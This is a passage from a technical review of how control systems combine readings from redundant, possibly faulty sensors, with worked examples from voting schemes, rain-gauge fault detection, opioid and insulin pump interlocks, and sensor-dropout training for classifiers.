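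Adding a third controller, which brings the participants to four, solves this. Each controller passes the value it received to the other two and takes the majority. If the source sends 80, 80 and 95, all three controllers end up with the same three values and choose 80. If the source is correct but one controller passes on a false value, the other two each have two correct copies and one false one, so they still choose the correct value.

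A single receiver doesn't face this problem, because it doesn't have to agree with any other receiver. It can tolerate one faulty source out of three, even if that source would have sent another receiver a different value. The same is true of several receivers whose actions don't have to match. In the ICE hospital architecture, one application can vote once and command both devices, although that makes the supervisor a single point of failure. Signed messages also weaken the requirement, since a controller can no longer misreport what the source sent.

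### Failures that sources share

The counts above limit how many sources may be faulty at once. How often a system exceeds that limit depends heavily on whether the sources fail independently.

Suppose each of three sensors has a 1% probability of failing to report a dangerous temperature. Two-out-of-three voting fails if at least two of them do. If they fail independently, the probability is

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

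or about 0.03%, more than 30 times better than one sensor. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables all three together. The shared part alone contributes 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. The remaining independent failures contribute about 0.027%, so the total is about 0.08%, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the shared causes.

| Change to the system | Probability that voting fails |
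|---|---|
| None (three sensors, 5% of failures shared) | 0.077% |
| Five sensors with a majority vote | 0.051% |
| Three sensors, with 2.5% of failures shared | 0.053% |

Adding two sensors helps about as much as halving the shared fraction of failures. But adding more sensors can never bring the first system below 0.05%, because shared failures disable all of them.

Safety engineers use the term beta factor for the fraction of failures that redundant sensors share. Designers who follow IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, or IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants, are expected to include these common-cause failures when they calculate the reliability of redundant sensors. The standards also use hardware fault tolerance, the number of faults that a subsystem can survive. Two-out-of-three voting has a hardware fault tolerance of one, whether the sensors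 share 1% of their failures or 50%.

Engineers reduce the fraction of failures that sensors share by using sensors with different measuring principles, makers, power supplies and mounting points, and by having different people maintain them. Different principles alone are not enough. At Buncefield, the switch and the gauge worked on different principles, but the same contractor supplied the switch and maintained the gauge.

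A receiving system that users assemble from other companies' devices may have no information about what its sources have in common. Two apparent sources can even depend on the same instrument, as when an OpenICE application recalculates the respiratory rate from a monitor's own data. If a program took a majority vote among the monitor's rate, the recalculated rate and a third source, a fault in the monitor could make the first two wrong, and they could outvote the third.

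### Two blocked rain gauges

Shared faults are especially hard to detect when the false reading is also a common correct one. Dust or debris can block a rain gauge, which then reads zero however much it rains. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024), a doctoral thesis on detecting faulty sensors, gives an example in which the system compares each of five gauges with its two nearest neighbours.

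| Gauge | Condition | Neighbours | Rain on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blocked | B and C | 0.0 mm |
| B | Blocked | A and D | 0.0 mm |
| C | Working | A and E | 5.1 mm |
| D | Working | A and B | 2.4 mm |
| E | Working | A and C | 3.3 mm |

Gauges A and B both read zero, so their readings support each other. A vote among A and its neighbours gives a dry day, as does a vote among B and its neighbours. Gauge D is working, but its two blocked neighbours outvote it.

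The thesis first proposes a rule that flags a contradiction when a gauge reports zero for several days while both its neighbours report rain. Tematelewo concludes that gauges A and B are broken, but the rule as written flags neither, because each always has one neighbour that also reports zero.

A later method in the thesis considers all the gauges together and searches for the smallest set of broken ones that would explain every inconsistency. The broken pair could be either A and B or A and D. D reported 2.4 mm of rain, which a fully blocked gauge can't do, so the answer is A and B. The designer can solve the voting problem here only because they know what the fault looks like.

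Comparing a gauge with more distant ones reduces the chance that a local dust storm has blocked them all, but rain is often local too, so distant gauges are weaker evidence. Two of the thesis's methods address this by repeatedly adjusting the weights. Every gauge starts with full weight, and the program predicts each reading from the others. Gauges whose readings differ too much from the predictions lose weight, and the program predicts again. In a cluster of blocked gauges, those at the edge tend to lose weight first, which makes the ones further inside easier to identify.

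Tematelewo tested the methods by replacing correct readings with zeros in records from 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya. The table shows how many days each method took, on average, to detect blocked clusters surrounded by working gauges in Oklahoma, when it missed 5% of faults and had a false-alarm rate of at most 20%. A dash means the method could not meet those limits.

| Gauges in the cluster | Method using up to five neighbours | Repeated weighting, Gaussian model | Repeated weighting, distance-based model |
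|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 71 | 56 |
| 4 | 37 | 48 | 73 |
| 6 | – | 47 | 53 |
| 8 | – | 42 | 35 |

The five-neighbour method, which the network in Kenya already used, was usually faster for small clusters but failed for clusters of six or more. Clusters at the edge of a network were harder because they have working gauges on fewer sides. In Kenya, no method could handle an edge cluster of four or five. A delay of over a month may be acceptable before sending a technician to a rain gauge, but it would be far too long for most controllers. The simulated faults were also simple, whereas real blockages may be partial or come and go.

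### Covariance intersection

Sources can also share ordinary errors without any of them being faulty. For example, two position estimates may both rely on the same satellite signal. Inverse-variance weighting would treat their errors as independent and overstate the accuracy of the combined estimate. If two sources each have a standard deviation of 1 m and always have the same error, their average still has a standard deviation of 1 m, but the formula gives 0.71 m.

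If the designer knows the correlation, the calculation can include it. Covariance intersection is a method for when the correlation is unknown. It takes two estimates, $a$ and $b$, with covariance matrices $A$ and $B$, which describe the size of the errors in each direction and how they are related. It combines them as follows:

$$C^{-1} = \omega A^{-1} + (1-\omega)B^{-1} \qquad\qquad c = C\left(\omega A^{-1}a + (1-\omega)B^{-1}b\right)$$

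The designer chooses the weight ω between 0 and 1, usually to minimize the combined uncertainty $C$. Without the weights ω and 1 − ω, the method would be inverse-variance weighting in several dimensions. Because the two weights add to one, the method never counts shared information twice, and $C$ does not understate the error whatever the correlation is.

Suppose one source locates a robot with a standard deviation of 1 m east-west and 3 m north-south, and the other does the reverse. With ω = 0.5, covariance intersection gives a standard deviation of 1.34 m in both directions. Treating the sources as independent would give 0.95 m, which may be too optimistic.

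For a single number, such as a temperature, the best choice of ω is always 0 or 1, so the method keeps only the source with the smaller stated uncertainty. It also assumes that each source states its uncertainty accurately. If a faulty transmitter reads 95 °C with a claimed standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the method would keep that reading over one from a working sensor with a larger stated uncertainty.

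### Weights learned from a source's record

A receiving system can learn how much to trust each source from its past readings instead of relying on its stated accuracy. If the system later obtains the true value, for example from a laboratory test, it can score each source against that. Learning which sources to trust is harder when the true value never becomes available.

Husain and Kaiser (2026), in *DGF-Asym*, tested a method for that case on simulated robots that had to find a goal together. Each robot combines its own camera's estimate of the goal's position with estimates that the others broadcast every three to five seconds. To score another robot, it looks back ten seconds and calculates

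$$U = |\text{own estimate then} - \text{own estimate now}| - |\text{peer's estimate then} - \text{own estimate now}|$$

U is positive if the peer's estimate was closer to the robot's current estimate than the robot's own earlier one was. The peer's weight is $10/(1+9e^{-U})$. A peer whose estimate was 2 m closer gets a weight of 4.5, one that was equally close gets 1, and one that was 2 m further away gets 0.15. Each robot also gives its own camera more weight when the other robots' estimates move towards its broadcasts more than usual.

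New peers start with U = 1, so the formula gives them a weight of 2.3, more than twice that of a source with a neutral record. That would be a poor default for a hospital or plant network, where a newly connected device may be the one that nobody has checked.

The researchers compared the method with three others. DGF is the same method with equal weights for all peers. AOL-C and AOL-1P also learn weights during operation. AOL-C compares estimates with the one that currently has the highest weight, while AOL-1P tries small changes to the weights and keeps those that increase its confidence. Each test had ten runs, and the goal moved four times in each run, giving 40 results. The table shows the results for five robots, one of which reported random positions at any given time.

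| | DGF-Asym | DGF | AOL-C | AOL-1P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median error of the group's estimate | 1.16 m | 4.39 m | 4.93 m | 5.26 m |
| Error stayed below the limit for 1 second | 85% | 42.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Error stayed below the limit for 10 seconds | 82.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Median time to reach the 1-second target | 349 s | 350 s | 148 s | 102 s |

The new method was much more accurate and stable, but slow, so a receiver that has to act within two minutes would gain little from it. The errors in metres are better evidence than the success rates, which are hard to compare because the limit for each method was its own typical error without faults.

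When 40% or 60% of the robots were faulty, the two AOL methods were more accurate, particularly in groups of ten. Husain and Kaiser suggest that the group average may understate how well their method works in these cases. In preliminary runs, the healthy robots stayed close to the goal while the faulty ones formed a separate group further away.

The simulated fault was probably easy to discount, because random positions rarely agree with each other or with the robot's later estimate. Sensors with a shared bias would probably be harder to discount, because they would consistently agree with each other.

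### When the majority is wrong

Husain and Kaiser's method scores each source against the receiver's later estimate, which depends partly on those same sources. The researchers acknowledge that this works only if the group's estimates generally move towards the truth. If most of the sources drift away from it together, the method scores them higher than the sources that don't.

Suppose the true temperature stays at 80 °C, but two of three transmitters drift upward and pull the system's estimate from 85 to 90. Ten seconds ago, the healthy transmitter read 80 and a drifting one read 88. Compared with the new estimate, the healthy transmitter was off by 10 degrees and the drifting one by only 2. The formula, applied to these temperatures in degrees, would give the drifting transmitter about 900 times the weight of the healthy one. A median would also be wrong here, but it would recover as soon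 as one of the drifting transmitters was repaired, because it has no learned weights to correct.

A majority can also be wrong without a shared fault, if most of the sources are poor. Suppose three independent sources answer a yes-or-no question, one of them right 90% of the time and the other two each right 60% of the time. The majority is right only 79% of the time, so the system would do better to follow the best source alone. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion, since the two weaker sources multiply the odds by only 2.25 when they agree, while the best source multiplies them by 9.

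*Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) compares majority voting with rules that follow the best-placed sources. In its example, five vehicles at a crossing share whether they see a pedestrian, and the system ranks them by how much of the crossing each one's camera covers and how large the pedestrian appears in its image. Under the two-expert rule, a vehicle changes its answer only if two higher-ranked vehicles both contradict it.

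In simulations with 20 systems, 52.7% of the individual answers were wrong at the start. The researchers report that majority voting corrected 8% and introduced new errors in 50%, while the two-expert rule corrected 50.8% and introduced new errors in 2%. Requiring more experts to agree made the rule less useful, and with four it corrected only about 33%.

These figures mostly follow from how the simulation was set up. It gave higher-ranked systems lower error rates, so the experts were more reliable, and a majority vote could hardly do well when more than half of the answers were wrong. The results don't show that such rankings are accurate in practice. If a high-ranked vehicle had a dirty lens, the rule could spread its mistake to the others.

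The ranking has one advantage over a score based on past agreement, since the system can calculate it without knowing how the sources voted. A fingerstick or a laboratory sample is also independent of the votes, and it measures the quantity itself. Even an occasional check of this kind can reveal that the majority is wrong, which agreement among the sources cannot.

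## Deciding what to do with a doubtful reading

The receiving system should decide what to do with a doubtful reading based on both how likely the reading is to be wrong and how much harm each possible mistake would cause.

### The expected-loss threshold

Suppose a pump can either keep running or stop. Let $p$ be the probability, given all the evidence so far, that running the pump puts the patient in danger. Let $M$ be the cost of running it when there is danger, and $S$ the cost of stopping it when there is none. Running the pump has an expected loss of $pM$, and stopping it has an expected loss of $(1-p)S$. Stopping is therefore better when

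$$pM > (1-p)S, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{S}{S+M}$$

Suppose that, for an opioid pump, missing a case of respiratory depression is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The pump should then stop when the probability of respiratory depression is above 1%. If an alarm is 90% likely to be false, that probability is still 10%, so the pump should stop. If a needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 9.9 units if the pump keeps running and 0.9 if it stops.

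If a glucose sensor reads too high, an insulin pump that corrects for the reading may deliver an overdose. If an overdose is 50 times as bad as a delayed dose, the pump should withhold the full correction when the chance that the reading is wrong exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A reading that is 97% likely to be right is therefore not good enough for a full correction.

The formula uses the probability of danger, which can differ from the probability of a sensor fault. For the insulin correction, the two probabilities are nearly equal, because the fault is what makes the dose dangerous. With an opioid pump, evidence that the oximeter clip has slipped makes a low oxygen reading less alarming but a normal reading more alarming. A program that used one trust score for both cases would get one of them wrong.

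Lost data are a harder case. *Prototyping Closed Loop Physiologic Control With the Medical Device Coordination Framework* (King, Arney and colleagues, 2010) reports that between 0.3% and 6% of patients on these pumps have respiratory depression, depending on the patients and the definition. Suppose 3% of patients develop it over two days, with the risk spread evenly. After an hour without readings, the chance that depression has begun unnoticed is about 0.06%, well below the 1% threshold, so the pump should apparently keep running.

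The harm from a needless stop depends on how long it lasts. Pausing a drug pump for one minute does almost no harm, because the patient at most waits a little longer for the next dose. Leaving it off all night because of a loose cable could do more harm than good. Stopping as soon as data are lost therefore makes most sense if somebody will restore the data soon.

### Who should set the costs

The ratios of 99 and 50 are illustrative, and reasonable people could choose very different ones. For the opioid pump, a ratio of 20 gives a threshold of 4.8%, and a ratio of 500 gives 0.2%. The alarm with a 10% probability of danger is above all of these thresholds, so choosing among them doesn't change the decision to stop. Stopping is right if missing respiratory depression is more than nine times as bad as stopping needlessly, and doctors who disagree about the exact ratio can probably agree on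 that.

A designer who sets an alarm limit is also choosing how much worse a missed danger is than a needless stop, even if they never discuss it. Setting a pump to stop at a 1% probability of danger, for example, implies that a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless stop. It would be better to state this ratio so that others can challenge it.

No single party is well placed to choose it alone. The maker has data from many patients but does not know the individual patient. Hospital staff know whether that patient has sleep apnoea, which raises the risk from opioids. The patient bears both kinds of harm and is the best judge of the pain. One sensible arrangement is for the maker and the regulator to set outer limits and for staff to choose within them after talking to the patient. At home, an adult with diabetes could make much of this choice. Someone who lives alone may give more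 weight to avoiding low blood sugar at night.

### Timed permission for an opioid pump

Because the network can lose a stop command, Mangharam and Pappas, in *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, propose that the supervisor instead send the pump permission to run for a limited time. If the supervisor stops renewing the permission or the network fails, the permission expires and the pump stops.

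King and colleagues built a prototype in which each permit to run the pump lasted one second. A simulator supplied a signal to a real pulse oximeter, and the pump, the respiratory monitor and the patient were software. The oximeter published readings twice a second and the respiratory monitor ten times a second. Each new reading triggered a program that checked the vital signs and, if they were acceptable, issued a permit. If a permit expired before the next one arrived, the pump disabled itself. In a version from Hatcliff and colleagues, the permit controls only the extra doses that the patient requests.

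The permit protects against a failure between the supervisor and the pump, but not necessarily against one between a sensor and the supervisor. In the prototype, the program stored the latest value from each device and ran whenever any device sent a new one. If the oximeter stopped sending data while the respiratory monitor continued, the program could keep issuing permits based on an old oxygen value. A timed permit needs a check on the age of stored values, which King and colleagues do not describe.

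The permit also has to be short enough that the pump stops before a patient can pass from the alarming region to the critical one, as Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues, in *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*, require. Mangharam and Pappas give these worst-case delays for their case study:

| Source of delay | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Oximeter | 1 |
| Network | 0.5 |
| Supervisor | 0.2 |
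| Pump's response to the message | 0.1 |
| Pump coming to a stop | 2 |
| Drug's effect on the patient | 10 |
| Total | 13.8 |

Their patient model assumes that oxygen saturation falls exponentially at a rate $\alpha$ towards a minimum $C$. The time from the alarm level $H_1$ to the critical level $H_2$ is then

$$t_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{H_1 - C}{H_2 - C}$$

Suppose the alarm level is 90%, the critical level 80% and the minimum 60%, and that $\alpha$ is 0.01 per second. The patient then takes about 40.5 seconds to fall from the alarm level to the critical level. In the worst case, the supervisor issues a permit just before it detects the problem, so the permit's full length adds to the 13.8 seconds. The permit can therefore last almost 27 seconds.

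If another patient's saturation falls twice as fast, the limit is about 6.5 seconds. If it falls three times as fast, the patient becomes critical after 13.5 seconds and no permit is short enough. The supervisor would then have to act at a higher saturation. A permit that is safe for an average patient may be too long for the patients who most need the interlock.

The ten-second figure for the drug's effect also seems too short. King and colleagues say that an intravenous opioid depresses breathing most strongly 5 to 10 minutes after the injection. The interlock prevents further doses, but a dose given a minute before the stop could keep making the patient worse after the pump is off, and the patient may still need treatment.

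### Delay and lost messages

A timed permit tolerates scattered message losses well. If the supervisor sends ten permits a second, each lasts one second, and the network loses 10% of messages at random, it would lose ten in a row about once in 35 years. But real losses tend to come in bursts, and the pump would stop every time someone walked out of wireless range for two seconds.

If every permit is delayed by a minute, permits still arrive ten times a second, and a pump that treats each one as valid for a second after it arrives will keep running on minute-old evidence. Each permit should therefore carry its time of issue so that the pump can reject old ones, which requires the pump's clock to agree with the issuer's. The permit must then last longer than the network's normal delays. If messages can take up to a second, a permit that expires one second after issue may have expired by the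 time it arrives.

Most of the published evidence on how such interlocks behave when the network is bad comes from models. Mangharam and Pappas used simulations of the patient to set the timing in a simpler model, then had a program check every sequence of events in that model. Among other things, they checked whether the patient never enters the critical region and whether the pump stops if the patient enters the alarming region. This is more thorough than any laboratory test, but it can't show whether a hospital's network stays within the assumed half-second delay.

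A physical test could help in choosing a permit's length. MGH MD PnP Lab's *Remote control safety and performance testing* (2023) describes a set-up for such a test at Massachusetts General Hospital. The lab connected a critical-care ventilator to a test lung and controlled it either at the bedside or from a web browser, through a commercial platform for connecting devices. Equipment on the network could add delay, vary the delay or reduce the bandwidth. The description reports no results, and a remotely controlled ventilator differs from an automatic interlock on a drug pump, so it provides a method for choosing the length but no numbers.

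### When stopping is also dangerous

An opioid pump can usually stop safely, but King and colleagues warn that stopping may not be appropriate, or even possible, for a system that controls blood sugar. Mangharam and Pappas conclude that automatic glucose control has "no trivial fail-safe mode". In type 1 diabetes, a long interruption in insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

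In laser surgery on the airway, the safe state is off for the laser but on for the ventilator. The laser can cut the patient's breathing tube and start a fire if the tube contains too much oxygen, so the team has to turn the oxygen down first. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* points out that failing to turn the ventilator back up afterwards could kill the patient.

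Timed permission still works for the ventilator if the permission is to pause it. King and colleagues mention a patient who died after an anaesthetist paused the ventilator for an X-ray, was distracted by dropped film and a jammed operating table, and forgot to restart it. If the pause had expired after a few seconds, the ventilator would have restarted automatically.

Kim, Sun and colleagues extend this idea to several devices in *A Framework for the Safe Interoperability of Medical Devices*. Each message from their supervisor contains a plan for the next few cycles instead of a single command. The laser's plan might be "allowed, allowed, off", while the oxygen supply's is "paused, paused, on". When a new message arrives, the device switches to the new plan. If messages stop, it finishes its current plan and stays in the last state, which the designer has chosen as safe for a lost connection.

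These plans can conflict if only one device loses contact. Suppose the laser keeps receiving new plans that allow its use, while the oxygen supply misses two messages and turns itself back on. The patient is then at risk of a fire even though each device followed its plan. The supervisor can avoid this by extending the laser's permission only after the oxygen supply has confirmed a longer pause. In Kim and colleagues' design, devices report their state in every cycle, and a filter checks that each plan is safe against network faults before the supervisor sends it.

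### Preset insulin delivery

When glucose readings are missing, commercial AID systems usually return to a preset rate, because the person still needs some background insulin and the pump already has a programme for it. After a long enough gap, Tandem's Control-IQ returns to the rates in the user's profile. The Omnipod 5 stops adjusting its delivery and gives the lower of the programmed rate and a rate it has learned from the user's recent insulin needs. Choosing the lower rate makes high glucose more likely than low glucose, which makes sense if an overdose is the worse mistake.

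The preset rate still has risks. If the algorithm gave a large correction dose just before the readings stopped, that insulin is still working when the preset rate begins, and the pump can no longer suspend delivery if glucose falls. The pump also may not switch to the preset rate if the sensor keeps sending falsely high values instead of stopping.

### Smaller doses and caps

A system that doubts a high glucose reading can also give part of the correction. Suppose the reading calls for 3 units of insulin, and the patient needs none if the sensor is faulty. A small excess of insulin is often harmless, but a large one can kill, so harm probably grows faster than the error in the dose, which can make a partial dose the best choice. If harm grew in proportion to the error, the best choice would still be the full dose or nothing. The table shows the best dose if harm grows with the square of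 the error and an excess is 50 times as bad as an equal shortfall.

| Probability of a fault | Best dose if harm is proportional | Best dose if harm grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 units | 2.4 units |
| 2% | None | 1.5 units |
| 10% | None | 0.5 units |

Reducing the dose gradually also means that a small mistake in the estimated fault probability has only a small effect. With the all-or-nothing rule, a change in the estimate from 1.9% to 2.0% would switch the correction off.

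A cap on the total dose is useful when the system has not detected a fault. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. The true level is 150 and the sensor is stuck at 300, so the algorithm gives a unit every half hour. In three hours, the patient would get 6 units, enough to lower glucose by 240 mg/dL, which is more than the true level. With a cap of 2 units in three hours, glucose would fall to about 70. But a patient whose glucose really is 350 would also get only 2 units in that time.

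Opioid pumps have a similar cap called a lockout interval, a minimum time between doses. With doses of 1 milligram and a lockout of seven minutes, a patient can get at most nine doses in an hour, however often somebody presses the button. But the pump calculates this limit from the concentration that staff entered. King and colleagues describe pumps programmed for 1 milligram per millilitre but loaded with a drug at 10 milligrams per millilitre. With that error, the patient could get up to 90 milligrams in an hour instead of 9.

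### DuoLoop and glucose-responsive insulin

Another way to limit the harm from a false glucose reading is to change the drug. *A Wearable, Dual Closed‐loop Insulin Delivery System for Precision Diabetes Management* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoLoop, which pairs a CGM-controlled pump with glucose-responsive insulin. A polymer holds this insulin and releases it faster when glucose is high. The polymer responds to glucose directly, so it does not share the sensor's faults. If the sensor reads falsely high, the pump still injects too much insulin, but less of it should become active because the patient's real glucose is lower.

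The researchers tested DuoLoop in diabetic rats. Glucose stayed in the normal range 98.8% of the time, compared with 92.1% under a conventional single-loop system. It was low 0.5% of the time instead of 4.0%, and high 0.7% of the time instead of 3.9%. The researchers call the test preliminary. They also claim that glucose fluctuated less with DuoLoop, but the standard deviation they print is higher for DuoLoop (2.44) than for the conventional system (1.42). The two numbers may have been swapped, since their other measure of fluctuation does support the claim.

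Their normal glucose range is 2.8 to 11.1 millimoles per litre (about 50 to 200 mg/dL), which includes readings that would count as low in a person. Good overall control is also only indirect evidence about the effect of false readings. A more direct test would be to feed the pump falsely high values and measure how far glucose falls.

The dosing experiments suggest that the protection is limited, so glucose-responsive insulin would still need a cap on the dose. The best dose, a single injection of 25 units per kilogram, kept the rats' glucose normal for about eight hours, but 30 units per kilogram, only a fifth more, made it too low. The insulin keeps glucose normal for 6 to 10 hours, whereas ordinary insulin wore off within three, so an excess could also take longer to wear off.

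### Asking for a second measurement

The system can also delay its decision and get more evidence, for example by asking for a fingerstick. A perfect, immediate check is worth at most the expected loss of the best action without it. The table shows this limit for the insulin correction, in units of one delayed dose.

| Probability of a fault | Expected loss if the pump gives the dose | Expected loss if it withholds the dose | Value of a perfect check |
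|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 25.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A fingerstick is most useful near the 2% threshold, where giving the dose and withholding it are almost equally bad. At 0.1%, it is hardly worth waking anyone. At 50%, the pump should clearly withhold the dose for now, but a fingerstick could still keep the patient from missing insulin they need.

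In a hospital, getting the second measurement often means calling a nurse. According to a recommendation in Hatcliff and colleagues' slides, it is critical that a monitoring system can reliably bring a competent professional to the bedside in time. This matters most after an opioid interlock has stopped the pump, because the last dose may still be taking effect. King and colleagues give the standard interval between nursing checks as four hours, which is far too long to wait.

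The call may have to travel over the same network that just failed, so the pump needs its own alarm. In its guidance on connecting infusion pumps, AAMI (2012) notes that wireless coverage varies widely between hospitals, and that hospitals must make sure their systems still work when a pump is out of contact. Pumps typically store their data during a gap and send them later, which preserves the record but does not help the patient in the meantime.

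### The cost of caution

A low threshold leads to many needless stops. If an opioid pump stops whenever the probability of danger is just above 1%, about 99 of every 100 such stops are unnecessary. The threshold is this low because the calculation counts each needless stop as a small harm. But stops interrupt pain relief, and King and colleagues associate good pain control with fewer complications and shorter hospital stays. For these pumps, they reject the view of some biomedical engineers that the only safe device is one that nobody takes out of the box.

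Staff may also turn alarms off, which is riskier than responding to them slowly. King and colleagues cite a heart operation in which a bypass machine took over the work of the lungs. Staff silenced the oximeter and carbon dioxide alarms during the bypass and did not turn them back on. They were then late to notice that the patient was not breathing, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage.

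The choice of threshold should allow for how often staff switch the interlock off. Suppose a strict interlock prevents 90% of overdoses while it is on, but staff switch it off for 20% of patients. It then prevents 72% overall. A looser interlock that prevents 80% while it is on, and that staff switch off for only 2% of patients, prevents about 78% overall, so it protects more people. These percentages are invented, but a hospital could measure the real ones.

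The first version of King and colleagues' control program withheld the permit if any vital sign was out of range, and the second also withheld it if a device raised an alarm. To reduce needless stops, the third withheld it only if the oximeter and the respiratory monitor both showed values out of range at the same time, so that a fallen finger clip would not stop the pump. This rule is dangerous for patients receiving extra oxygen, because their saturation can stay normal while their breathing slows. The third version would then keep the pump running even though the respiratory monitor had detected the problem.

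### The VPIA trial

A small trial in Singapore shows how often a cautious interlock can interrupt treatment. Sng, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia*, tested a morphine pump called VPIA on 19 women after gynaecological surgery. The pump gave 1 milligram per request, with a lockout that started at seven minutes. It averaged oxygen saturation and heart rate over 15-second periods and responded in stages:

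- If a vital sign crossed its safety limit, or if a whole period had no reading, the pump paused.
- If the vital signs had recovered by the end of the pause, it resumed with a longer lockout.
- If they had not recovered, it sounded its own alarm.
- If they were critically abnormal, it stopped giving doses until a doctor or nurse had reviewed the patient and restarted it.

Fourteen of the 19 patients had at least one pause. The median was five pauses, and one patient had 21. Ten patients had an emergency stop. Even so, the median pain score after 24 hours was 0 out of 10 at rest and 3 during movement, and the patients were satisfied overall. But at 12 hours, at least one patient rated her pain during movement at 10, and at least one strongly disagreed that the monitoring did not interfere with her treatment.

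None of the patients had a clinically significant respiratory event, but the trial had no control group, so it is unclear how much the pump contributed. The emergency stops in ten patients may have protected them from danger or may have been needless. Even with no serious events in 19 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 15%, well above the 0.3% to 6% that King and colleagues report for respiratory depression with ordinary pumps.

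In the trial by Sng and colleagues, patients' oxygen saturation was below 95% for a median of 1.9% of the time. Patients in an earlier study spent about 65% of the first night after surgery below that level. Sng and colleagues suggest that the pump may explain the difference, but patient selection is at least as likely an explanation, since the trial excluded anyone with sleep apnoea or a history of significant respiratory disease. They also acknowledge that artefacts in the signals could cause false alerts. They attribute the pump's pauses to low oxygen or a slow heart rate, but do not report how many of those readings were false or how many pauses came from missing data.

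## Learned models and language-model agents as receivers

The pumps and interlocks described so far follow rules that a designer wrote. A receiving system can also be a trained model, which learns from examples how to turn readings into a classification or a command. A hidden Markov model keeps a probability that the sensor is faulty, but an ordinary classifier doesn't unless its designer adds one. If its only classes are walking, standing and pushing a cart, it divides all the probability among those three, even when the sensor is unplugged and every reading is zero.

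The model's confidence is a poor substitute for that missing variable. A designer can calibrate a model so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, but the calibration may no longer hold when a fault makes the inputs unlike those used for calibration.

### Losing one of three motion sensors

In *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a classifier depends on each of its sensors. The classifier assigned two-second windows of recordings to one of seven activities. The recordings came from logistics workers wearing motion sensors on the left, trunk and right. The researchers trained the classifier on four people, tuned it on two more and tested it on another two.

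They scored it by macro-F1. For each activity, the F1 score combines precision (the share of windows given that label that really show the activity) with recall (the share of the activity's windows that get the label). Macro-F1 is the average over the activities, so rare ones count as much as common ones. After fixing the classifier, the researchers added simulated faults:

| Fault | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
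| None | 0.696 |
| Right sensor delayed by 0.1 seconds | 0.665 |
| Trunk sensor silent for a fifth of each window | 0.586 |
| Noise at 10% of the normal standard deviation | 0.564 |
| Noise at 25% of the normal standard deviation | 0.506 |
| Left sensor missing | 0.492 |
| Right sensor missing | 0.435 |
| Trunk sensor missing | 0.365 |

The delayed sensor did the least damage, but its delay was only a tenth of a second, compared with a two-second window, so this doesn't show that longer delays are harmless.

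The researchers then added a selector with three options. It could accept the classifier's answer, request one sensor's data again, or hand the decision to a higher-level controller. It compared their expected costs, with a wrong answer costing 1:

- Accepting costs $r$, the estimated probability that the answer is wrong.
- Requesting sensor $j$ costs $r - b_j + 0.10$, where $b_j$ is the expected reduction in that probability and 0.10 is the price of a request.
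- Handing over costs 0.30.

Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being wrong, and new data from the trunk sensor should cut this by 45 percentage points. Requesting the data then has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.30 for handing over and 0.60 for accepting the answer, so the selector requests it. If the expected reduction is only 20 points, the expected loss of a request is 0.50 and the selector hands over instead.

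The selector ranked a missing trunk sensor as the best one to request in 98.5% of windows, and a missing left or right sensor in all of them. But the researchers had supplied a quality value for each sensor, with 0 for a missing one, so these results are weak evidence of how well the selector could find a fault by itself.

A better test of the selector is how often its top choice would have corrected a wrong answer. Restoring a single sensor could have corrected the answer in 12.5% of the windows with faults, and the selector's top choice did so in 85% of those. Since 33% of the original answers were wrong, even perfect choices could have corrected only about 38% of the errors.

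| Policy | Wrong answers among those accepted | Average cost per window |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 33.0% | 0.330 |
| Take the selector's mix of actions at random | 32.9% | 0.319 |
| Always hand over | – | 0.300 |
| Use only the classifier's confidence | 14.7% | 0.250 |
| Use the selector | 13.8% | 0.240 |
| Choose perfectly with hindsight | – | 0.074 |

The selector did much better than random choice but only slightly better than a simple confidence threshold. Most of its benefit came from handing over, which it did in 57.5% of windows. It requested a sensor in only 8.9%. When the researchers raised the penalty for requests until the selector stopped making them, its overall average penalty was still no more than 0.242.

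The averages also don't show a serious failure when workers were standing. The selector accepted the classifier's answer for 16% of those windows, and all of the accepted answers were wrong.

In a smaller test on a wind turbine, the same approach reduced wrong accepted answers from 20.1% to 8.0% while handing over only 7.3% of windows. All the turbine data came from a single lightning event. In the test on workers, the researchers developed and evaluated the selector on the same kinds and severities of fault, so its performance on other faults is unknown.

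### Training with missing sensors

A designer can make a model less dependent on any one sensor by removing sensors during training:

1. Take a training example and its correct label.
2. Blank or corrupt the readings from one or more randomly chosen sensors.
3. Adjust the model so that it gets closer to the correct label despite the damage.
4. Repeat this many times with different sensors.

*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) tested this on an event detector with eight sensor channels and measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a real event higher than a non-event. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With four channels missing, this training raised the AUC from 0.741 to 0.982, and it didn't hurt performance when all eight were present. With seven missing, the AUC rose only from 0.543 to 0.586, probably because one channel carries too little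 information.

The gain from training with missing sensors can be much smaller. In *HeteroWear* (2026), an activity-recognition model kept 76.0% of its normal score after losing sensors, and training with missing sensors raised this to 81.1%. Training the model only to fill in hidden readings didn't help, as it then kept 73.9%.

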